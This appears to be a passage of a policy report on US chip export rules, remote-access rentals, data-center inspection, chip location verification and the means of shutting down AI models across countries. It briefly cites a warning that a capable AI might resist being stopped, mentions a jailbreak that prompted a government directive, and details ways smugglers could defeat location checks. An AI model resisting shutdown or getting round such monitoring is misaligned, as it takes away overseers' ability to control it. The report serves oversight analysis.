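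Some Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where exports did not need a license. The November 2023 rule closed that route by basing the license requirement on where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters. A Singaporean or Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, as Megaspeed did with Alibaba.

Renting differs from smuggling, in which the chips themselves go to China, though the same supplier could do both. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. A license for chips going to Malaysia can help prevent smuggling because BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave. The license does less to control renting unless its conditions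 also cover the buyer's customers.

*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reports that the US government was still considering limits on remote use at the end of August 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title is the current administration's term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

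Its main provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be anywhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although Johnson described it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

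The rule applies to the shipment of a chip and to later changes in its use, but it does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. If a data center in Norway imported chips for European customers and then rented a large number of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator would need a license for the change. Operators that already provided significant computing power to such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

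BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or posts for users of shopping sites and social media. That exemption could matter to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run large recommender systems and also develop general-purpose models on similar chips. An operator would have to know which of these its customer was using the rented chips for.

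A separate provision does depend on location. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exemption can apply where the American company is the recipient or the end user. Firmus, an Australian company, might therefore be able to import chips into Malaysia without a license if OpenAI counts as the chips' end user.

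The table shows how the rules treat several arrangements involving advanced American chips. "Large" means above the threshold for significant computing power.

| Operator | Site | Tenant | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Malaysia | French developer | No, with reports to BIS |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | French developer | Yes, because of the country |
| Norwegian company | Norway | French developer | No |
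| Norwegian company | Norway | Chinese developer, large | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Approved Emirati AI company | UAE | None; it uses the chips itself | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Approved Emirati AI company | UAE | Chinese developer, large | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Other Emirati company | UAE | None; it uses the chips itself | Yes, because of the country |

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. An American developer that copies its weights to a data center in Abu Dhabi therefore needs no export license specifically for the weights. Any security conditions would have to come from the license for the chips, the developer's contract with the operator or another law. BIS had argued in 2025 that chips and weights both needed controls because they create different risks, and repealing the weight control did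 not remove the risk of theft.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second:

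1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can provide about 757 H100s before it reaches the threshold. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. For chips just under 21,000 TPP, the ceiling in BIS's January policy on sales to China, it takes 572 to exceed it.

These clusters are small by current standards. At the ratio in Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate, 758 H100s would need about one megawatt. If the 8,000 chips Moonshot was discussing in Europe were H100s, they would be about ten times the threshold.

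A cluster below the threshold would be of little use for training a leading model from scratch. At 40% of their maximum sixteen-bit speed, 757 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. They could still adapt an existing model or serve one to customers. Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes and would fit in the memory of 35 H100s, so 757 could hold about 20 copies, or somewhat fewer after allowing for working memory.

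The rule counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one unit. A training run split between two buildings would need such links, so the provision should work well against large training jobs. Inference would not need them, so a Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies to serve its model. The text appears to allow this, although the rule also covers indirect access, and BIS could treat an arrangement designed to avoid the threshold as evasion.

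### Whether the rule closes the gap in the UAE

The November rule has dealt with much of the problem with Chinese customers that Just Security warned about four months earlier. Morgan Lewis points out that, under the July rule, a place on the UAE list does not override the end-use controls in part 744 of the export regulations. Those controls include section 744.24, so an approved Emirati company can buy chips for its own work without a license but needs one to rent a large number of them to a Chinese developer.

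The rule still allows smaller rentals and rentals for recommender systems. A more serious weakness is that it depends on what companies know about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere, with Chinese ownership hidden behind several layers. BIS requires exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, and US export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. An operator that ignored obvious signs could therefore still be liable, but one that investigated honestly might not discover well-hidden ownership.

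The old licenses had an advantage here because their reporting requirements gave BIS regular information about the site. If an approved company falsely said it had no large Chinese customers, BIS would have to find out from suppliers, intelligence agencies or the Emirati government. The November rule also does not restore the security conditions attached to G42's earlier chips. It restricts who may rent computing power but does not protect an American model from theft by someone at the site.

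### What a license can secure after delivery

A license is most effective before the chips are exported. BIS can withhold them until a buyer finishes its fences, cameras and access controls, discloses its owners and puts restrictions into its customer contracts. The United States can enforce these conditions without police powers in Malaysia or the UAE.

After chips are delivered, BIS has to rely on threats. Suppose a Malaysian company has 10,000 advanced chips in Johor and keeps renting them to a Chinese developer after February 17 without a license. BIS can't enter the building or cut the power, and the company could ignore a fine if it had no assets the US could seize. BIS could add the company to the Entity List, a blacklist that would cut it off from new American chips. US export rules also restrict anyone from servicing goods they know are involved in a violation, so Nvidia and other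 suppliers might have to stop providing repairs and software updates, though the chips would still run, at least until enough of them failed.

These penalties should deter a company that wants to buy every new generation of chips, such as G42, whose plans depend on years of American supplies. They would be much less likely to deter a company set up for one contract, which can earn its money from the chips it has and then close. BIS has tried to address this by threatening host countries as well. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip purchases. Malaysia might then use its police and courts to enforce a rule that the United States could not enforce there itself.

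The United States would first have to discover the violation. Technical location checks could reveal that some chips had left Johor for China, but not that a Chinese developer was renting chips that had stayed at the licensed site. To identify the developer, BIS would need customer records, payment records or an informant inside the company.

The exporting country's policy may change faster than the data center does. A building can last for decades and its chips for several years. The United States announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, abandoned it that May, exempted named Emirati buyers in July 2026 and imposed new limits on tenants that November. The November rule could change again, since BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". A developer that wants lasting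 protection for its weights would be safer writing the security requirements into its contract with the operator, along with the right to inspect the site and to withdraw the model if the operator breaks them.

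## Inspecting a data center and checking where its chips are

An auditor can test a model over the internet, read the developer's documents and check cryptographic proofs from the chips without knowing which country the chips are in. But someone has to go to the building to count the chips, trace the cables between them or check the seals on their cabinets, so the data center's location largely determines who can carry out these inspections.

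| Check | What it can show | Who can allow or compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model through an interface | How the model responds to the tests | The developer, or a regulator with authority over it |
| Reading documents and records | What the companies wrote down | The company that holds them, or a regulator with authority over it |
| Checking remote attestation (a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and software) | Which chip answered, and what software it is running | The operator, usually with the chip maker's help |
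| Counting chips and tracing cables | How much compute is there, and which machines work together | The operator and the building's owner, or the host state |
| Checking seals | Whether anyone has opened or moved equipment since the last visit | The operator and the building's owner, or the host state |
| Interviewing staff at the site | What the technicians have seen | The staff and their employer, or the host state |

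### Testing a model from a distance

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they run. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The developer must provide access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine it for refusing.

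Neither article gives the Commission a right to enter a data center. In competition cases it can enter a company's premises and examine its records, but only inside the EU. To inspect chips in Johor, it would need the operator or the Malaysian government to cooperate.

For many questions about a model, it matters little where the chips are. A model with the same weights and settings behaves in much the same way in Johor as in Finland, so evaluators can measure its ability to write malicious software from either place. But they can't tell from the model's answers whether customers get the same version. A developer could send the evaluators' requests to a more cautious model, or keep a more capable one for its own staff. Attestation could help if the server proved which weights it had loaded, but it would cover only servers the developer had disclosed.

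### Who can enter the building

Foreign officials need the host state's permission to enter a data center, so officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally check on American goods abroad with the host government's consent. If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases from the United States harder.

Private auditors usually get into a data center through a contract, which binds only the companies that signed it. OpenAI could negotiate the right for its auditors to inspect the chips Firmus runs for it in Malaysia. If another company owned the building, Firmus's lease would also have to allow the inspections. Large cloud companies often give customers a report from an outside auditor instead of admitting each customer's inspectors, partly because many customers share a building.

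A government can strengthen private audits by requiring such contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to obtain the right to access, inspect and audit technology suppliers that support their critical functions, including suppliers outside the EU. A similar rule for AI developers could get auditors into a data center in Johor without giving the EU any power over Malaysia, although Malaysia could still refuse the auditors visas.

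### Counting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how BIS or an accredited auditor could inspect a site. The company would first send a list of the chips' serial numbers and a plan of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers). The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph those chips and report any differences.

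A fairly small sample can reveal a large theft. If 10% of the chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the inspectors need to check about 300 to have a similar chance of detecting it. This assumes that the company doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, and that the inspectors can recognize a fake.

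Inspectors may be shown fake equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of company representatives, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. Inspectors can also verify the identity of a switched-on chip cryptographically, which takes longer than checking a sticker but is harder to fake.

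Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the data center. Export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many should be in a particular building today. BIS requires inventory logs from data centers it has approved as validated end users, but its general recordkeeping rules don't require them.

Because inspections are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald also assess cheaper ways to check on chips. The effectiveness ratings in this table are their own judgments.

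| Method | Effectiveness | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | The company could substitute a false video feed |
| Video tour directed by the auditor | Medium | Staged equipment or false video |
| Surprise request to send in particular chips | High | BIS would need a registry of chips and their owners |
| Signal delay | High | It works only after someone has installed and connected the chips |
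| Export documents | Low | Forgery |

For a surprise request, BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The disruption should be small, since data centers already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

This method's rating seems too high. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might bring back a few chips before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established shipping company, which would make this harder. Asking for dozens of chips at once would also make it harder.

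### Inspectors under an international agreement

No international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter AI data centers. If countries adopted one, each country that joined would have to admit inspectors to data centers on its territory, including those run by foreign operators. Inspectors would not need a separate contract with every company, although the country might need new domestic laws to make companies cooperate.

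*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the technology that governments would need for an international halt to dangerous AI work. Periodic data center inspections, continuous monitoring and outside evaluations of models got the highest rating, which meant that no technological obstacles remained. Auditors placed permanently inside AI companies got a medium rating. These ratings don't measure whether the United States or China would agree to admit inspectors, who might learn about military projects or have a chance to steal model weights.

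Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with the host countries, and it leaves cameras in containers that reveal tampering to watch nuclear material between visits. But its early inspections focused on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a broader range of information about each country.

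Inspectors could make the same mistake with AI if they visited only the data centers that governments declared. They might find every chip in place at those sites while an undeclared cluster elsewhere trained a prohibited model.

### Finding data centers from satellite images and power use

Large clusters are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to detect than data or algorithms because large-scale training needs so many chips and so much power. Satellite images can show a data center's buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units roughly indicate how much power the site can use.

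Epoch AI tracks the largest data centers using satellite images, construction permits and company statements. When it launched its database of frontier data centers in November 2025, the sites it listed had an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide. Coverage was therefore far from complete, even though the database focused on very large projects, most of which their owners had announced.

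An estimate of power can be converted into a rough number of chips. At Pilz and Heim's 2023 ratio of about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the number for a one-gigawatt site is:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 ≈ 800,000 H100s

Newer chips use more power each, so the site would hold fewer of them, but they also do more work per watt. An analyst therefore needs to know which generation is inside. The building may also be half empty. Records from the power company would show how much electricity the site uses, but the analyst would need the company or the host state to cooperate to get them.

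Small clusters are much harder to find. A cluster just over the threshold in BIS's November rule needs only about one megawatt of power and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Satellites could help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but they would be of little use in enforcing the November rule against small operators.

### Measuring a chip's distance by signal delay

Satellite images can't show whether the chips in a building are the ones that an exporter sent there. The chips can supply some of this information themselves. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how to estimate a chip's distance from the time it takes to answer a message:

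1. The verifier sets up a trusted reference server, or landmark, at a known location.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
5. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance.

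Because the signal has to travel both ways, at about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time − processing time) × 100 kilometers per millisecond

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Johor, Malaysia. The signed answer arrives after 6 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond the chip spent signing it. The remaining 5 milliseconds of round-trip travel time put the chip within 500 kilometers of Singapore. It can't be in China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. But parts of Indonesia are also within 500 kilometers, so the answer doesn't prove that the chip is still in Malaysia.

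If a smuggler took the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, a round trip through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler could add delay but could not shorten the time light needs for the trip. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is weak evidence of where it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence. IAPS recommends setting a time limit and treating the location of any chip that misses it as unverified.

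A chip in its declared location can still miss the time limit because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm and Munich, covering 11,050 kilometers instead of the direct 7,500. In another case, messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. The verifier can reduce these errors by putting landmarks closer to the chips.

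Other errors could help a smuggler. If the verifier subtracts 3 milliseconds for processing but the smuggler's equipment needs only 1, the chip can be 200 kilometers farther away than the calculated limit. The safest choice is to subtract nothing and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

The speed limit also depends on the route. Radio signals travel at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond, faster than signals in fiber, so a smuggler with a radio link could keep a chip farther away than a fiber-based limit implies. At the higher speed, the 5-millisecond answer would put the chip within 750 kilometers, and nobody could get around that limit. When IAPS tried this stricter test with real network timings, it found that honest chips would often fail, perhaps more than half the time.

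Some verifiers might instead estimate a chip's location from normal internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum. A smuggler could defeat this method by renting a private fiber line with a more direct route. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad, Russia, to Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 kilometers away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which anyone with a large cluster to hide could afford.

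Published estimates of the method's precision vary, mainly because landmarks are closer together in some places than in others. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a precision of 79 kilometers for a B200 chip in an area with many landmarks and 298 kilometers for an older V100 farther from such an area. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Any of these would be precise enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but none would reliably distinguish two neighboring data centers.

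### Trusting the key and the reference server

The timing proves only that a device with the chip's key is near the landmark. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap computer in Johor could sign the answers while the chip worked in Shenzhen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than with existing chips.

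The verifier also has to trust the landmarks. A hacker who controlled one could report false times for every chip that landmark checked. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a device's estimated location by about 700 kilometers. Landmarks inside a country that helps smugglers would be the most exposed, since its agents could physically reach the machines.

These weaknesses help explain why experts disagree about how ready the method is. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest rating, meaning it lacks even a working prototype, but they were considering secure hardware features that chips don't yet have. Avellar and Grunewald say a simpler version that measures delay already works on H100s, and they think governments could introduce it within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*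 (2025) also describes it as feasible, though imprecise.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the simpler version would cost less than $1 million for the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The simpler version should work well against a reseller who wants to avoid attention, but less well against a government prepared to take chips apart.

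### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced a location tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It began as optional software that customers installed themselves, and it locates chips using their security features instead of GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Their records can be used in BIS audits, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

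Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News relays a report that the tool's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100 and H200.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. If they were all B200s, 100,000 would equal about 227,000 H100s, or just over 1% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. The new requirement should raise that share. It would apply to a rental company like Megaspeed, but not to a buyer of smuggled chips, who has no reason to install the software. BIS would need a registry of the chips that should be reporting to notice that smuggled chips were missing.

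### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks a legal requirement. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's text does not require signal-delay checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the department could instead choose periodic on-site audits or inventories. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists statements from companies as an option. A company's statement is much weaker evidence than a visit or a signed reply from the chip, so the law's effect would depend heavily on which method the department chose.

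Rehman objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, which would give a company time to hide evidence. Rehman has no legal background, but the Super Micro indictment supports the concern, since someone has to prepare replica servers before inspectors arrive. The word "periodic" allows the department to order surprise visits but does not require it to.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, said in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's questions. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product make it hard to argue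 that basic tracking is infeasible, but it is still uncertain whether it can withstand a determined government.

Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches" that would let someone disable chips remotely. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a version of the bill that explicitly does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. Under that text, a failed location check could lead to an investigation or penalties, but the law would not require the chip to stop working.

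The Chip Security Act is close to passing. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include the Act and two related bills. Congress still had to vote on the final package.

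### What cloud operators can see

Locating a chip does not show what it computes or who is using it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check that could confirm that a chip in Malaysia had not gone too far away. The result would be the same whether the chip was training a language model, forecasting the weather or sitting idle.

The operator knows more. It has the customer's name and payment details, and it can see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, how much power they use and how much data moves in and out. From these records it can estimate the largest amount of training that the customer could have done. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and uses them at 40% of their maximum sixteen-bit speed, the total is:

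10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. The operator can't tell from the total whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or served a finished model to users. Patterns of use give some clues, because a large training run usually keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while the load from serving users often rises and falls over the day.

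A data center's operator often can't see its customers' data. Customers can encrypt the data they store, and contracts and privacy laws may forbid the operator to look at it. Confidential computing uses the chip's security features to protect data from the operator's administrators even while the chip is processing it. An operator that provides the model as well as the machines may be able to see requests and answers, but one that only rents out machines generally can't.

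Rules that depend on what chips are used for can be hard to enforce. BIS's November rule, for example, exempts rentals for recommender systems. An operator can see that ByteDance has rented thousands of chips, but it may have to ask ByteDance what the chips are doing. Attestation could prove which program the chips had loaded. But many companies use the same general-purpose software to train recommender systems and language models, so the operator might also need to examine the model or the data.

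An auditor could check whether an operator's reports match its records of the computing capacity it has supplied. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits moderately effective, but no export control agency uses them yet. An audit of one operator would miss a customer that divided its work among several. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report the compute used for training, which would let a government add up the totals.

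Inference is harder to monitor than training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that customer checks for training typically deal with large, identifiable companies and long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent automatically by software. Examining those requests would also expose users' private information.

Ansari rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. None was adequate when a highly capable state ran the model. A state that controls the operator could falsify the customer records, keep auditors out and send evaluators to a different model. Moving the chips to another country would help only if it also took the operator out of that state's control.

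## Shutting down a model that runs in several countries

A developer, cloud company or government can stop a model that runs in several countries by acting at different levels, from user accounts to the data centers' power supply. Location matters much more at some levels than at others.

### Where someone can stop a model

| Point | Who acts | Rough time | Must anyone be on site? | What may keep running |
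|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer | Seconds to minutes | No | The model, for the developer's own staff |
| Serving software | The developer | Minutes | No | Copies outside the developer's control |
| Control plane | The tenant's or operator's administrators | Minutes | No | Copies with other operators |
| Machines | The operator | Minutes remotely, hours by hand | Sometimes | Copies on other machines |
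| Network links | The operator or telecom companies | Minutes remotely, hours by hand | Sometimes | The model, cut off from its users |
| Power | The building's owner, the grid company or the host state | Seconds to days | Usually | Copies in other buildings |

The times assume that the people responsible are prepared and willing.

A developer can cut off users by closing their accounts or cancelling the digital keys that customers' software sends with each request. This also stops AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, because an agent needs a new answer from the model for each step. It does not stop ordinary programs that an agent has already started on other machines. The developer can cut off only some users, such as one customer or everyone connecting from one country.

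The serving software loads the model's weights onto the chips and passes requests to them. Engineers in one office can shut this software down in every region, or switch customers to an older model so that their products keep working.

The cloud operator can use its control plane to suspend a tenant's account in all regions at once, without the developer's help and without knowing what the chips are computing. But it can't shut down copies that the developer runs on a competing cloud.

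Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets the operator switch them off remotely, even when the main software has failed. If this fails too, technicians have to shut the machines down in person. A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 12,500 eight-chip servers. At a minute per server, ten technicians would need about 21 hours to unplug them all, so they would probably cut the power to whole rows instead.

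Disconnecting a data center's network stops a model running there from answering outside users or acting on outside systems. A training run inside the data center could continue, since it needs little outside contact. Large sites have several cables from different companies, and someone has to disconnect all of them.

Cutting grid power to a data center may not stop the model for a while, because data centers have batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or more. The building's staff would have to turn those off too. Some data centers have an emergency button that cuts power to a whole room in seconds, but it also shuts down every other customer's machines there.

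Forcibly shutting down one data center can also have little effect on the service. When a data center goes offline for any reason, a large service's software automatically sends requests to other regions and may start replacement copies of the model there. Unless someone also stops that software, the work can move to another country within minutes.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) warns that a capable AI system might also resist an attempt to stop it. In that case, the most dependable controls are those the model can't reach, which could include the operator's administrator accounts and the building's power switches.

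### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. According to Perez, it was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable 5 had extra filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

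The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models available. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. It obeyed the directive but objected that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

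Most of this account comes from Anthropic. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the evidence justified it.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak. The company restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the directive.

The US government stopped the models by sending a letter to one company, which then cut off users around the world. The government needed no host country's consent, and nobody had to enter a data center. Moving the chips to Malaysia or Norway would not have changed this. A host state could have shut down only the copies on its own territory.

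The speed of the shutdown depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and it went further than the order required. Anthropic could have blocked people who connected from abroad, since internet addresses show roughly where users are. But a French citizen in Boston would then have kept access, and an American in Paris would have lost it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that developers and their customers need to consider whether they should be able to check users' nationality.

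Anthropic also kept the weights and could restart the models when the government allowed it. If someone else had held a copy of the weights, closing accounts would not have stopped them from running the models.

The case worried politicians in countries that depend on American technology. In a debate four days later, the British MP Chi Onwurah cited it as evidence that a foreign government's decision could interrupt Britain's public services, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

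### Orders to the developer and orders to the building

A government with authority over the developer can use a single order to stop every copy the developer controls, in any country. It can also ask for something less drastic, such as disabling one capability. Officials may struggle to confirm that the developer has obeyed, because an outside test shows only that the public service has stopped.

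An order to the building's owner or operator can work even if the developer refuses, and officials can watch the power use fall. However, the government has to know which building to close, and it normally needs to be the host state. Closing the building may also cut off hospitals or banks that use it.

Few laws provide for either kind of order. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, including national laws, international agreements and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specifies how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

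Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no evidence that anyone stopped the AI in about 80% of them. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents, and news reports may leave out a later shutdown, so that figure could be too high. When AI caused harm through information, such as deepfakes, someone usually had the practical means to stop it but lacked clear legal authority. When vehicles, robots or agents caused harm, usually no one had the technical means to stop them. A new legal power would therefore help most with harm caused through information.

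The table compares four laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who would have to act | What the government could seek | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies that offer the largest models as a service | A slowdown, suspension or shutdown | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| UK new clause 12 | Data center operators | Shutdown of a data center or of AI systems in it | Rejected by the government |
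| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The developer of a general-purpose model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | In force |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Companies that develop, use or provide AI | Emergency shutdown | In force |

#### The US bill

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. It covers models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a model to others through an online service and, together with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it.

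A cloud company that sells access to a covered model could meet this definition, but a landlord that only provides the building and power would not. A developer that only publishes its model's weights for download would probably be exempt too.

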